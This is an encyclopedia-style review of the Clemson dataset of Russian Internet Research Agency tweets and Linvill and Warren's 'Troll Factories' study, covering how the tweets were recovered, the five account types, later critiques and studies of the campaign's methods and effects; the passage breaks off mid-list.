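# The Clemson dataset of Internet Research Agency tweets and the "Troll Factories" study

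## The Internet Research Agency and how its tweets were collected and published

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg, Russia, whose paid staff ran social media accounts under false identities in support of Russian state interests. Many of the accounts posed as Americans before and after the 2016 US presidential election. Twitter suspended them, which removed their tweets from public view. In 2018 Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, professors at Clemson University in South Carolina, recovered nearly three million of these tweets, and the news site FiveThirtyEight put them online for anyone to download. In their working paper *Troll Factories* (2018), Linvill and Warren sorted the English-language accounts into five types and argued that the IRA used them as specialised, interchangeable parts, as a factory would. The journal *Political Communication* published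 a later version in 2020.

"Troll Factories" uses the handle, the public name of a Twitter account, as its unit of study. It describes the IRA's handles as troll accounts, meaning that people ran them, whereas software runs a bot.

### The company and the indictment

Much of what the public knows about the IRA's organisation comes from a US criminal indictment of February 2018, which the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reprints. According to the prosecutors, the company registered with the Russian government in July 2013 and from 2014 occupied an office at 55 Savushkina Street. It employed hundreds of people, with departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance. (Charlotte Magazine's *Clemson Profs Unveil Russian Trolls' Information War, Tweet By Tweet* gives a higher figure of roughly 1,000 employees by 2015.) Its main funder was Concord,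 two companies controlled by the businessman Yevgeniy Prigozhin. By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded 73 million roubles ($1.25 million). This covered the IRA's share of "Project Lakhta", which was aimed at audiences in Russia and other countries as well as the United States.

A department that staff sometimes called the "translator project" handled the American work. The IRA had set it up by April 2014, and more than 80 employees worked there by July 2016. Two employees toured nine US states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. The people who ran the accounts worked day and night shifts to suit American time zones, and managers circulated lists of US holidays so that posts would match them. In May 2014 the stated goal was to spread distrust of the candidates and of the political system in general. By early to mid-2016 the operation also supported Donald Trump and disparaged Hillary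 Clinton.

The indictment charged 13 people and three companies. No trial had tested these allegations when prosecutors published them, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* says the charges include no claim that the conduct altered the election's outcome.

### From a list of names to an archive

Twitter identified the accounts to Congress in stages. In November 2017 the Democratic members of the House Intelligence Committee published a first list of 2,752 handles. In January 2018 Twitter (2018) reported 1,062 more. It also emailed 677,775 people in the United States who had followed one of the accounts, or had liked or retweeted its posts, during the election period, and later notified more people, bringing the total to about 1.4 million. Those people could not look back at what they had shared, because suspending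 the accounts had removed their content from the site. On 18 June 2018 the House committee released an updated list of 3,841 handles.

Researchers therefore had the account names but not the tweets, and some collected whatever copies they could find. *Disinformation Warfare* (2018) used an archive of Twitter's public 1% sample and recovered 27,000 tweets from about 1,000 of the accounts. *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* (2018) recovered many more for a single year, with 538,166 original tweets from 1,032 accounts.

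Linvill teaches communication. Warren is an economist who studies how organisations work, and the working paper focuses on an economist's question, how the IRA structured its campaign rather than what it wanted. The two began talking about the first list at a board-game night over the 2017 winter holidays. They had access to Social Studio through Clemson's Social Media Listening Center, which held a contract for it. Businesses mostly use the program, made by Salesforce, to follow what people post about them. Social Studio had collected tweets while they were public, and its archive still held many that Twitter no longer displayed.

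Searching by account was unreliable once Twitter had suspended the account, but Linvill and Warren found that a keyword search for "tweet from" followed by the handle returned all the account's tweets. It also returned tweets from unrelated accounts with similar handles. A search for the IRA handle @Brooooke, for example, brought in ten others, such as @\_Brooooke\_. Linvill and Warren spent about two months cleaning the results and removed 17,980 tweets from these unrelated accounts.

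They then removed 24 handles that were on Twitter's list but did not seem to take part in the campaign. Six sold diet and exercise products, payday loans or essay-writing services, and 18 seemed to belong to ordinary people. For the working paper they also set aside every handle that tweeted mainly in a language other than English, most often Russian. The table accounts for all 3,841 handles on the June 2018 list, with the tweets each group sent between 19 June 2015 and 31 December 2017, the period of the working paper.

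| Group | Handles | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 663,740 |
| Left Troll | 230 | 405,549 |
| News Feed | 54 | 567,846 |
| Hashtag Gamer | 110 | 216,895 |
| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 |
| Too little activity to classify | 178 | 10,838 |
| Mainly not in English | 1,472 | 828,219 |
| Commercial, or apparently genuine people | 24 | 154,832 |
| No tweets in the period | 1,034 | 0 |

The first five rows are the account types, whose names roughly describe their personas, or invented identities: right-wing partisans, left-wing partisans, local news services, players of Twitter word games, and spreaders of a hoax about poisoned turkeys.

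### The public release and its errors

FiveThirtyEight received the data on 25 July 2018 and published them on 31 July. The release included languages that the working paper's sample left out and covered a longer period. The accompanying description, FiveThirtyEight's *3 million Russian troll tweets*, gives a total of 2,973,371 tweets from 2,848 handles, dated from February 2012 to May 2018. The researchers believed they had essentially every tweet since 10 May 2015 for the 2,752 handles on the first list, and since 19 June 2015 for the 946 that FiveThirtyEight counted as new in June 2018. Earlier coverage is partial, so a rise in activity between 2014 and mid-2015 may only reflect more complete collection.

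Each row covers one tweet and gives its text, the handle, the time of posting, the language and region that Social Studio assigned, the account's follower numbers at that moment, and whether the tweet was a retweet. Linvill and Warren added their own classification of the account, which has eight labels: the five types plus Non-English, Commercial and Unknown.

Readers checked the published files closely, and the most useful report came within two days from a user of the code-sharing site GitHub. bet4a (2018), in *Irregularities matching authors in the dataset with the 2017/2018 Congressional lists*, compared every handle with the two lists and found five that were on neither, along with 17 that had two different account numbers. Warren replied in the same thread that three of the five did not belong in the data. The keyword search had included two of them by accident. The third was an alias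 of an account that was not a troll but had once shared a handle with a listed one, and the researchers had failed to remove it. The other two were former names of real IRA accounts. For example, he thought JennaTraveller was the first handle of Jenn_Abrams, one of the best-known IRA personas, because the account number was the same and the follower count continued smoothly across the name change.

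The double account numbers had more than one cause. Software rounded some of the very long numbers as the data passed from Twitter through Social Studio and a statistics program. In other cases, two unrelated accounts seemed to have used the same handle at different times, and Linvill and Warren had tried to keep only the one Twitter had named. bet4a later found three account numbers in the files that belonged to live accounts Twitter had never suspended. The number of handles in the dataset is therefore not exactly the number of accounts. FiveThirtyEight's description also swapped the definitions of "following" and "followers".

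A revision on 27 August 2018 removed the stray accounts and some duplicates, fixed the display of account numbers and added Twitter's ID number for each tweet. Some errors remained, and FiveThirtyEight's list of open issues still includes one report of German tweets tagged as Swedish and another of four records with no valid account number.

Twitter made the most serious kind of error when it included real people with no link to the IRA on its first list. Linvill and Warren worked with journalists to trace four of them. The June 2018 list left out these four but still included the 18 apparently ordinary users described above. According to FiveThirtyEight, the researchers removed 19 wrongly listed handles.

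### First uses, and a correction from Venezuela

People began using the data immediately. By 6 August the programmer Simon Willison had built a searchable version, which he described in *Analyzing US Election troll tweets with Datasette* (2018). On 10 August BuzzFeed News' *Russian Trolls Swarmed The Charlottesville March* (2018) examined how the accounts had reacted to the violence at a far-right rally in Virginia a year earlier, and reported that Right Trolls were most active in the summer of 2017. Days later Bloomberg's *Russian Trolls Amped Up Tweets for Pro-Trump Website's Content* (2018) counted 177,105 English-language posts in three weeks of that summer, three times as many as in the three weeks before the election. A large share promoted articles from one partisan website, Truthfeed.

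Much of this was wrong, through no fault of the reporters. On 8 February 2019 Twitter removed 228 accounts from its IRA list because it believed that a separate network in Venezuela ran them. Bloomberg's *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) acknowledged that the change invalidated central parts of Bloomberg's earlier article. According to the Clemson researchers, most of the 228 accounts had appeared in mid-2017 and produced the apparent surge, while the IRA's own activity had not surged. The change also undermines the working paper, which had interpreted the same spike as a decision by the IRA to concentrate its resources on Right Trolls. The Right Troll row in the table above almost certainly includes Venezuelan tweets. Linvill told Bloomberg that he and Warren were revising their data.

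### Twitter's own archive

The Clemson files stopped being the largest source in October 2018, when Twitter released what it described as the full archive of the operation. The release covered 3,841 IRA accounts, with over nine million tweets and activity going back to 2009, and 770 accounts that appeared to come from Iran. Exact totals differ between studies, partly because Twitter kept adding and withdrawing accounts. *Russian trolls speaking Russian* (2020) counts 9,691,682 tweets in the files released up to September 2019, while the supplement to *Asymmetric Flooding as a Tool for Foreign Influence on Social Media* uses 9,041,308.

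About half the tweets in the larger archive are in Russian. DFRLab, a research group that saw the archive early, concluded in *#TrollTracker* that the operation had first targeted Russian speakers and only later turned the same methods abroad. *Russian trolls speaking Russian* shows that the number of accounts tweeting in Russian peaked in April 2015. The complete part of the Clemson data begins just after that peak, so anyone relying on those data alone would underestimate the IRA's domestic work.

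The Clemson files remained useful after Twitter released its own archive, because Twitter disguised the identity of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers and did not include account types. *Asymmetric Flooding as a Tool for Foreign Influence on Social Media* solved both problems by matching individual tweets by ID number, a field FiveThirtyEight had added in its August revision. Once one tweet matched, Linvill and Warren's label could be applied to everything else the account had posted. The merger added around a million English-language tweets from before the election to the million or so in the Clemson data. Some of the added tweets probably date from before mid-2015, so the figure does not measure how much the keyword searches missed.

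### Who is missing

Both archives rely on Twitter's judgement about which accounts belonged to the IRA, and Twitter has never published its criteria, as *Disinformation Warfare* pointed out early on. *Analysing user identity via time-sensitive semantic edit distance (t-SED)* (2019) notes that the Clemson data may therefore not represent the whole population of Russian trolls. Wrongly included accounts have been identified because real people complained or Twitter changed its mind, but missing accounts are much harder to detect. In January 2019 Twitter disclosed 418 further accounts that mostly seemed to come from Russia and behaved like the IRA's, but said it could not firmly attribute them. Outsiders cannot easily improve on Twitter's list by searching for similar accounts, a method that Twitter called flawed because such operators imitate genuine users.

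Company officials told Bloomberg that one trait the Venezuelan accounts shared with the IRA's was that their operators had opened them using the same obscure internet-phone provider. If Twitter found IRA accounts largely through traces like this, it would have caught accounts that staff opened in batches more readily than those they set up carefully one at a time. The surviving sample would then make the IRA look more like a factory than it was, which would bear directly on the working paper's argument.

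## The five account types and how well they hold up

### How Linvill and Warren sorted the accounts

Linvill and Warren set aside the non-English, inactive, commercial and apparently genuine accounts, leaving 1,875,029 tweets from 1,311 of the 3,841 listed handles. They could not classify 178 of these handles because they had tweeted too little, often fewer than ten times, so the five types are based on the other 1,133.

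The two researchers developed the types from the accounts themselves. Both read each handle's tweets, noting its hashtags, its cultural references and the issues and candidates it favoured. They also followed the links that still worked and considered names such as @BLMSoldier. They then looked for patterns and grouped similar handles together. Near the end, they asked an outsider who knew the subject to play devil's advocate.

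To check the result, each researcher independently classified the same 50 handles. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which makes allowance for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The coders' alpha was 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the 50 handles had roughly the same mix of types as the full set, the coders disagreed on only two or three. All the disagreements were about accounts with very few tweets.

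The alpha is high, but the two coders had devised the categories together while reading these same accounts. It doesn't show whether a new coder working from written definitions would classify the accounts the same way. It also doesn't show that the IRA divided its accounts this way, since two coders can agree perfectly on a distinction the company didn't use.

### The five types

More than half of the classified handles are Right Trolls (617 handles, 663,740 tweets). They posted nativist and populist messages under hashtags that real conservatives used, and all of them supported Donald Trump once he was the Republican nominee. On the day of his inauguration, @LeroyLovesUSA wrote, "We're FINALLY evicting Obama." Unlike mainstream Republicans, they rarely mentioned taxes, abortion or regulation, and they often attacked moderate Republicans. Most gave few personal details, and their profile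 pictures typically showed attractive young women.

Left Trolls (230 handles, 405,549 tweets) posted socially liberal messages about gender, religion and especially race. Many imitated Black Lives Matter activists. @Blacktivists, for example, tweeted "Justice is a matter of skin color in America." Before the election, Left Trolls praised Bernie Sanders, Hillary Clinton's rival for the Democratic nomination, and attacked Clinton.

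The word "troll" is misleading for both groups because it suggests someone who picks fights with strangers. In later work, Linvill found that users who engaged with IRA accounts overwhelmingly supported them, especially when the account posed as a member of an ideological group.

The 54 News Feed handles (567,846 tweets) had names like @OnlineMemphis and @TodayPittsburgh and linked to real local news. A typical headline, from @KansasDailyNews, was "Barton County finds new revenue with oil well." A few covered world affairs, often from a pro-Russian angle. For example, @todayinsyria linked to the Syrian state news agency.

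News Feeds make up about 5% of the classified handles but sent 30% of their tweets, an average of more than 10,500 each, compared with about 1,100 for Right Trolls. There are eleven times as many Right Trolls as News Feeds, but they sent only about 17% more tweets. Any statement about what the IRA "mostly" did therefore depends on whether one counts handles or tweets.

Hashtag Gamers (110 handles, 216,895 tweets) played a popular Twitter word game in which one user proposes a hashtag, such as #ThingsILearnedFromCartoons, and others supply the punchline. Many of their jokes were harmless. The political ones often resembled Right Troll material, as when @LoraGreeen answered #WasteAMillionIn3Words with "Donate to #Hillary", but the same account also made fun of Trump's supporters.

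The last type, Fearmonger (122 handles, 10,161 tweets), comes from a single hoax invented by the IRA. Around Thanksgiving 2015, these accounts spread a story that Koch Foods, an American poultry company, had produced turkeys contaminated with salmonella, and that people who bought them at Walmart had fallen ill. @Peter_Downs_Up wrote, "Poisoned #turkey on Thanksgiving?!" Some of the tweets also blamed the Koch brothers, well-known political donors who have no connection with the company.

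Linvill and Warren labelled a handle a Fearmonger if it tweeted only about Koch Foods, or if it stopped tweeting after a long run of tweets about it. Several Fearmongers had begun as Right Trolls and then switched completely, the only exception to the finding that handles kept to one type. Unlike the other four types, this one is defined by a single story over a single holiday. It describes a job the IRA gave to a batch of accounts, so there is little reason to expect a Fearmonger type in another operation.

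### Did the IRA use the types differently?

The working paper's main argument is about how the IRA used the account types, so differences in content are not enough to support it. The table shows the combined daily output of each of the four large types. The standard deviation measures how much that total varied from day to day, and the last column gives the standard deviation divided by the mean.

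| Type | Mean tweets per day | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 716 | 1,347 | 1.9 |
| Left Troll | 437 | 655 | 1.5 |
| News Feed | 613 | 380 | 0.6 |
| Hashtag Gamer | 234 | 610 | 2.6 |

News Feeds tweeted at a fairly steady rate, while the other types tweeted in bursts. Hashtag Gamers became more active in early 2016 and had almost stopped tweeting by the summer of 2017. The misattributed Venezuelan accounts probably inflate both Right Troll figures.

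Linvill and Warren compared the four types with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks the daily totals of all the types together, from lowest to highest, and checks whether some types rank higher than chance would explain. They did (p < 0.001). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the types had very different numbers of handles, so their daily totals were almost bound to differ. The test also ignores the order of the days, so shuffling each type's daily totals at random would give exactly the same result. It therefore cannot show that the types responded differently to events.

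The hourly figures around particular events are more informative. On 19 October 2016, the day of the last debate between Trump and Clinton, Hashtag Gamers' output rose sharply while the other types posted very little. Many of the Hashtag Gamers' jokes were about the debate, under tags such as #RejectedDebateTopics, and most appeared before it began. In mid-September, Left Trolls were quiet throughout, and Right Trolls posted heavily after a bomb exploded in the Chelsea district of New York. On 12 September activity shifted from Hashtag Gamers to Right Trolls, and on 14 September it shifted back.

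Linvill and Warren chose these periods from two and a half years of data, so they are illustrations, not a systematic test. They make it hard to believe that all the accounts simply posted whenever staff were at work, but they don't show who ran each type. The alternation in September could have come from separate teams on different shifts or from one team that changed roles during the day.

### The "industrial" claim

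Linvill and Warren concluded from these patterns that the IRA's work was "industrial", meaning that it built accounts to a few standard designs and used accounts of the same design interchangeably. One Right Troll could replace another, for instance after a Twitter ban, but could not replace a Hashtag Gamer. They also wrote in *That Uplifting Tweet You Just Shared?* (Rolling Stone, 2019) that the IRA quickly replaced personas that were shut down.

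The evidence that the account types specialised is stronger than the evidence that accounts within a type were interchangeable. Right Trolls posted a mean of 1,076 tweets each, with a standard deviation of 2,950, so a minority of accounts did much of the posting. Popularity was also uneven. *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* (Freelon and Lokot, 2020) examined about two million replies to IRA accounts. It grouped the genuine users who wrote them by which accounts they answered. In one right-wing group, 85.5% of the replies went to @TEN_GOP, and in another, 83.4% went to @Jenn_Abrams.

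Some of that concentration comes from the method, which tends to build a group around any very popular account. Even so, the IRA could not have replaced @TEN_GOP with a new account, which would have had no audience. The comparison with interchangeable parts fits the many obscure accounts much better than the few famous ones.

The 2020 journal version keeps the five types and the claim that the operation was industrial. It covers a much longer period, from 9 September 2009 to 21 June 2018, so the working paper's counts and daily averages do not apply to it. Its abstract is slightly more cautious, describing the behaviour of the types as "different" rather than "radically different". The subtitle changed from "The Internet Research Agency and State-Sponsored Agenda Building" to "Manufacturing Specialized Disinformation on Twitter". Linvill and Warren had already made these changes by June 2019,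 when they presented the study at a conference in Stockholm.

### Can a computer recover the labels?

If the types reflected only the judgment of two readers, a program should struggle to reproduce them. Kim and colleagues tested this in *Analysing user identity via time-sensitive semantic edit distance (t-SED)* with Right Trolls, Left Trolls and News Feeds. They left out Hashtag Gamers because their hashtags made them too easy to recognise, and Fearmongers because there was too little material.

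They divided 733 accounts into 307 for training, 170 for tuning and 256 for the final test, and drew 50 random tweets from each account. The program labelled each test tweet by finding the most similar training tweets, and each account then took the commonest label among its tweets. The distance between tweets *i* and *j* was

D(i, j) = dist(i, j) × exp(θ|tᵢ − tⱼ|)

The first term measures how many words must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one tweet into the other, with less weight given to swaps between words that people use in similar contexts. The second term grows with the time between the two tweets, at a rate set by θ. A tweet from the same week therefore counts as closer than one from a year earlier with equally similar wording.

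Kim and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines the share of accounts given a label that were labeled correctly with the share of accounts of that type that the program found. A perfect score is 1. The program scored 0.86 across all accounts and 0.78 when the three types counted equally, which is a stricter test because only 22 of the test accounts were News Feeds. Logistic regression, a standard text classifier, scored 0.75 and 0.55. Timing accounted for most of the improvement, since the program still scored 0.84 and 0.76 with the time term but no allowance for similar words.

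*Predicting the Role of Political Trolls in Social Media* (Atanasov, De Francisci Morales and Nakov, 2019) used the same three types but added information about networks. It represented each of 917 accounts by the hashtags it used, the users it mentioned and the language of its tweets. A classifier trained on the Clemson labels was correct 89.6% of the time, compared with 68.7% for labeling every account a Right Troll. The mentioned users were slightly more useful on their own than the hashtags or the language.

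They also tried a harder version in which the program never saw the Clemson labels. Instead, they trained it on ratings of news outlets as left, right or centre, applying each outlet's rating to the accounts that linked to it, with centre standing for News Feed. Accuracy fell to 78.5%, still about ten points better than the simple guess. This result is more interesting because the program could not copy Linvill and Warren's judgements, although the researchers had still told it to look for three groups corresponding to theirs.

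*Asymmetric Flooding as a Tool for Foreign Influence on Social Media*, by the political scientists Cirone and Hobbs, uses an algorithm that clustered accounts mentioning the same users and chose the number of groups itself. The paper reports that the clusters were nearly the same as the hand labels. The evidence, in the article's supplement, is a pair of network diagrams that omit the less active half of the accounts. Linvill and Warren disagreed with each other only about accounts with few tweets, so the labels have been tested least where they are most doubtful.

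These results show that the accounts differ in what they wrote, when they wrote it and whom they mentioned, so the main types are very unlikely to be imaginary. They don't show that the IRA organised its work by these types, because a program could learn almost any consistent division of the accounts by subject, including ones that nobody at the IRA thought of. Kim and colleagues, for instance, found smaller clusters inside the News Feeds, including one for violence and unrest and another for federal politics. They also found that the types were fairly distinct in September 2016 but much harder to tell apart in April 2017, so the labels may fit the accounts better during the election campaign than after it.

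### Other ways to divide the accounts

The most common complaint about the five types is that they group together accounts that should be separate. Left Troll is the clearest case. Freelon and Lokot sorted the people who replied to IRA accounts into ten communities, and those who answered accounts posing as Black Americans formed a separate community from those who answered accounts posing as progressives. In each of the two, nearly 70% of replies stayed inside the community. Almost all the popular tweets in the Black community were about race, either denouncing racism or celebrating Black achievement, whereas many in the progressive community attacked Trump and evangelical Christians. Freelon and Lokot grouped the audience, not the IRA's accounts, but an operator would have had to write differently to reach each audience.

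Cirone and Hobbs found a different problem with the same type. They paid online workers to label 900 tweets from June to November 2016, half from Left Trolls and half from Right Trolls. Between June and September, 54% of the Left Troll tweets were about politics or social justice, compared with 75% of the Right Troll tweets. In October and November, the Left Troll share fell by 19 percentage points, while the Right Troll share hardly changed. Individual Left Troll accounts had shifted toward music and other entertainment.

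Cirone and Hobbs suggest that the IRA may have been "flooding" left-leaning users with entertainment to distract them from the election, as some authoritarian governments do at home. They acknowledge that they cannot establish the motive, and apolitical tweets also help an account win followers. An account could keep the same persona while its content changed a great deal, and the label Left Troll does not show that change. Linvill himself has used a finer scheme. According to *Mapping the Russian Internet Troll Network on Twitter using a Predictive Model* (Dassanayaka, Swed and Volchenkov, 2024), he and his co-authors sorted tweets from the month before the election into seven behaviours, such as "attack left", "support right" and "camouflage".

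In *"Donald Trump is my President!" The Internet Research Agency Propaganda Machine*, Bastos and Farkas (2019) doubt that the News Feed accounts were as neutral as they looked. They classified accounts using categories from twentieth-century propaganda theory, based on whether the source of a message is open ("white"), hard to identify ("grey") or disguised as someone in the target population ("black"). Of the 799 accounts they could classify, 42% were black, 40% white and 18% grey. The white accounts were openly pro-Russian and tweeted mostly in Russian and Ukrainian, so the working paper's English-only sample largely excluded them.

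Bastos and Farkas found that the accounts posing as local news favored crime and disaster. @LAOnlineDaily took all its headlines from the Los Angeles Times, and about half of its tweets that they coded mentioned deaths or a risk of death, compared with about a quarter of all the IRA tweets they coded. But local newspapers report a lot of crime, and Bastos and Farkas did not make the more important comparison, with the Los Angeles Times itself. Only one person coded the tweets, so there is no measure of agreement between coders like Linvill and Warren's.

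If the News Feeds did select frightening stories, then the Fearmongers were not the only type of account that spread fear. Other types also spread falsehoods. Freelon and Lokot found invented stories among the most replied-to tweets of the political accounts, especially on the right, including a claim by @TEN_GOP that Clinton had covered up a child-trafficking investigation.

Dassanayaka and colleagues sorted accounts by whether their profiles presented them as news outlets, organisations, politically committed individuals or ordinary individuals. They object that the News Feed type mixes supposed news outlets with accounts that posed as people interested in politics, and give Special Affair as an example. Their scheme separates an account's claimed identity from its opinions, which the five types combine. But it puts Black To Live, a supposed Black activist group, in the same category as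 Heart Of Texas, and so loses the political difference that would have mattered most to their readers.

None of these alternatives is a clear replacement for the five types. Most divide them more finely or sort the accounts by some other property, and several support the original scheme. Freelon and Lokot, for example, started from the behaviour of genuine users and found separate communities around news accounts and hashtag games, as well as left and right. The Clemson labels also cover every English-language handle with enough tweets to judge, whereas Bastos and Farkas had material from only about a fifth of the accounts on Twitter's list. Anyone can download the Clemson labels and check them against the tweets.

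For most purposes, it makes sense to keep the four large types, split Left Troll when race is relevant, and treat Fearmonger as the name of one episode. The types describe how the accounts appeared to American users. They don't correspond to the company's departments listed in the 2018 indictment, which were divided by skill, such as graphics, data analysis and search-engine optimisation.

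## How the accounts were run and what effect they had

### Who ran which accounts

The account types do not show which employees ran which accounts. In a podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *How Russian Twitter Trolls Influence Society and Elections with Patrick Warren* (2018), Warren said he thought one person might run accounts of every type. Linvill and Warren likewise interpreted the hourly switches between Hashtag Gamers and Right Trolls in September 2016 as operators concentrating on one type at a time. That is a reasonable guess, but Twitter's records are not enough to confirm it because they link each tweet only to an account.

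### How much was done by hand?

Linvill and Warren assumed that people ran the accounts but did not test this. Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2020) called the IRA's accounts bots in *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact*, but did not test that either.

The best evidence of human labour is that the accounts tweeted less on Russian public holidays. In *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) counted English-language tweets sent between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Russian time, the IRA's day shift. The number fell by 35% on holidays such as Victory Day. The drop remained when they allowed for the season, the day of the week and American holidays, and it was larger for original tweets than for retweets. Software would have kept tweeting at its usual rate, so people must have produced a good part of the output. The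 rest could have come from software or from staff who worked through the holiday. The study does not separate the account types.

The News Feeds are the most likely exception. Each account steadily posted about 11 copied headlines a day and never retweeted or replied to anyone. Either a person or a simple program could have done this work.

Twitter's own release records the application that sent each tweet, as *Russian trolls speaking Russian* notes, which helps in checking whether tweets were posted automatically. *Disinformation Warfare* counted these applications in its sample. Half the tweets came from Twitter's website, where someone normally has to type or click. About 38% more came through services such as twitterfeed (13.4%), Twibble.io (9.0%) and IFTTT (8.6%), which can post items from a news feed automatically. IFTTT accounted for only 1% of ordinary users' tweets. In *Who Let The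 Trolls Out?*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) repeated the count on Twitter's full release and found that the Russian accounts had at first posted almost entirely through twitterfeed, which closed in October 2016.

Neither count separates the account types, and both include accounts that tweeted in Russian and German. Anyone could settle most of the question by joining the Clemson labels to Twitter's application field. Until someone does, it is safe to describe the accounts that argued, joked and replied as "run by hand", but that description is doubtful for the News Feeds.

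Even if the News Feeds posted automatically, someone could still have influenced the choice of headlines. Linvill and Warren compared some of the News Feeds with the local outlets they copied, over the couple of months before the election. According to Warren, the word "shooting" appeared in about 3% of the News Feeds' headlines and about 1.5% of the outlets' own. He mentioned "murder" and "violence" as other examples. Bastos and Farkas had found that the local accounts favoured crime, but they did not make this comparison.

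Warren called the result preliminary and was unsure whether the difference was big enough to matter, since it amounts to one or two headlines in a hundred. He thought the purpose was to make American society seem less stable. An operator could have produced the same imbalance by connecting an account to a newspaper's crime page, without reading the headlines.

### Three phases

In *Engaging with others*, Linvill and Warren (2020) followed the accounts over time and divided their activity into three phases. They took the tweets from Twitter's archive, the account types from their earlier study and the follower counts from Social Studio. Only Right Trolls, Left Trolls and Hashtag Gamers interacted much with outsiders, so the analysis covers those three types.

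In the introductory phase, new accounts wrote their own posts and replied to prominent users in the community they were meant to join. These replies peaked in autumn 2015. Replies from Right Trolls peaked again in summer 2016, after a new batch of these accounts appeared early that year, which suggests that replying depended more on an account's age than on the political calendar. Over the first 1,000 tweets of an average Left or Right Troll, replies to outsiders fell from about 15% of its output to less than 5%.

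The growth phase lasted until about August 2016. The accounts now posted roughly equal amounts of original material and retweets of people outside the IRA's network. Their average number of followers rose throughout. The median rose much less, especially for Left Trolls, so a minority of accounts probably gained most of the new followers.

In the autumn of 2016 the Right and Left Trolls changed again, tweeting far more, with retweets of accounts outside the IRA making up over 90% of their posts. Linvill and Warren call this the amplification phase. The Hashtag Gamers did not go through it. Between October 2016 and May 2017 the IRA retweeted more than 100,000 different outside accounts, some of them repeatedly.

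To see whether the IRA chose unusual people to retweet, Linvill and Warren compared them with people retweeted in ordinary political discussion. They randomly sampled 200,000 retweets from 2 million non-IRA tweets that mentioned "Trump" or "Clinton" between 1 and 7 October 2016, and identified the users who had written the original tweets. Compared with those users, the people the IRA retweeted had fewer followers, tweeted less and were less likely to have a verified account. Their profiles also tended to match the politics of the troll that retweeted them.

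Linvill and Warren suggest that the IRA wanted to make these people more prominent because they were already spreading messages it liked. The data also fit more mundane explanations. A person with few followers is more likely to notice a retweet and follow the account in return, so retweeting small accounts is a good way to gain an audience. Retweeting is also quicker than writing and needs less English. The comparison sample is narrower than the IRA's activity, too. It contains only tweets from a single week that named one of the two candidates, whereas Left Trolls often retweeted Black activists.

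The two researchers list other limits. They studied one operation and relied on a set of accounts that Twitter chose without explaining how. They could match follower counts to only 70–80% of the tweets, and on days without a count they used the most recent earlier one. They looked up the outside accounts in January 2019, when 13% of the ones the IRA had retweeted were already gone.

### The burst of 6 October 2016

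The IRA's busiest day was 6 October 2016, when its accounts sent about 18,000 tweets. Left Trolls were the most active. Starting at noon UTC, they and the Right Trolls tweeted at a very high rate for at least 14 hours, with a second burst the next morning. At about 8:30 p.m. UTC on 7 October, WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, released the first emails that hackers had stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign.

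Linvill and Warren believe that the IRA knew the emails were coming and was preparing a hostile audience for them. The Left Trolls did not mention the emails, but according to Warren, they retweeted and tagged strong supporters of Bernie Sanders who already suspected that Clinton had been given an unfair advantage in the primaries. These people were the most likely to react angrily to the leak, so having them active and visible when it arrived would have helped the IRA.

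This explains the choice of targets well, but the only evidence for it is that choice and the timing, and neither shows that the IRA knew about the emails. The timing is also less striking because the same weekend brought a damaging recording of Trump, the *Access Hollywood* tape, and the first official US intelligence statement on Russian interference. A burst on almost any day that week would have come just before something important. Right Trolls were also busy on 6 October, and one of them, @hyddrox, retweeted an attack on Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, that had no obvious connection with Podesta.

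A bigger problem is that the new pattern continued until May 2017, seven months after the emails came out, and may have begun weeks before the leak. *Engaging with others* dates the Right Trolls' move to amplification to mid-September in one passage, but gives 6 October for both types in another. The burst therefore looks at least as much like the start of the campaign's last phase, a month before the election, as like preparation for the leak.

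The working paper also compared the burst with a "very similar" one among Right Trolls in the summer of 2017, much of which Twitter later attributed to Venezuela. By 2020 Linvill and Warren put less weight on the date. They still saw some evidence that the IRA had chosen it because of the emails, but wrote that the exact timing was "not particularly important" to the strategy they described.

### Why amplify other people?

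Warren told the Technology Policy Institute that the IRA changed its method because inventing stories had failed. Nobody took up the hashtag for the poisoned-turkey hoax, and Twitter soon closed the accounts. After that, he said, the IRA mostly promoted misleading claims that were already circulating, and relied increasingly on real people to make them. Freelon and Lokot's findings show that it did not stop inventing stories completely.

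Warren proposed that the IRA could use retweets to encourage people with extreme views to post more, since someone who gets two replies and a retweet will probably keep tweeting, while someone who gets no response may lose interest. This could bring those people from the edge of a conversation to its centre. The left and the right would then look more extreme to each other, even if nobody believed anything the IRA itself wrote. Warren called this "second order agenda setting" and described it as a hypothesis.

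He also thought the IRA considered its work a success. Its accounts had become better at gaining followers, per day and per tweet, and they had tweeted more in the year after the election than in the year before. The comparison of tweet volume is now less reliable, because it used data that still included the Venezuelan accounts.

### Did the tweets persuade anyone?

Researchers can measure how far the IRA's material spread more easily than whether it changed anyone's mind, but their measurements of spread disagree. Two studies by largely the same team used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each posting of a link temporarily raises the chance of further postings. This lets researchers estimate how many later postings an earlier one caused. *Disinformation Warfare* used 27,000 tweets and found that the IRA had little influence on the spread of news, except for links to the Russian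 state broadcaster RT. Zannettou and colleagues used over nine million tweets and found the Russian accounts extremely influential in spreading links on Twitter. The larger collection probably gives the better estimate of spread, but people can share a link without changing their opinions.

In 2018 Warren said that he and Linvill had no evidence that the campaign had any impact. Their main difficulty was the lack of a control group, because it was hard to identify Twitter users whom the campaign had not reached, directly or indirectly. Two later studies partly solved this problem by using existing surveys from other projects.

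Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, used two surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats, taken a month apart in October and November 2017. Twitter gave them the undisguised list of IRA accounts, so they could see which respondents had interacted with one between the surveys. They looked for changes in six things:

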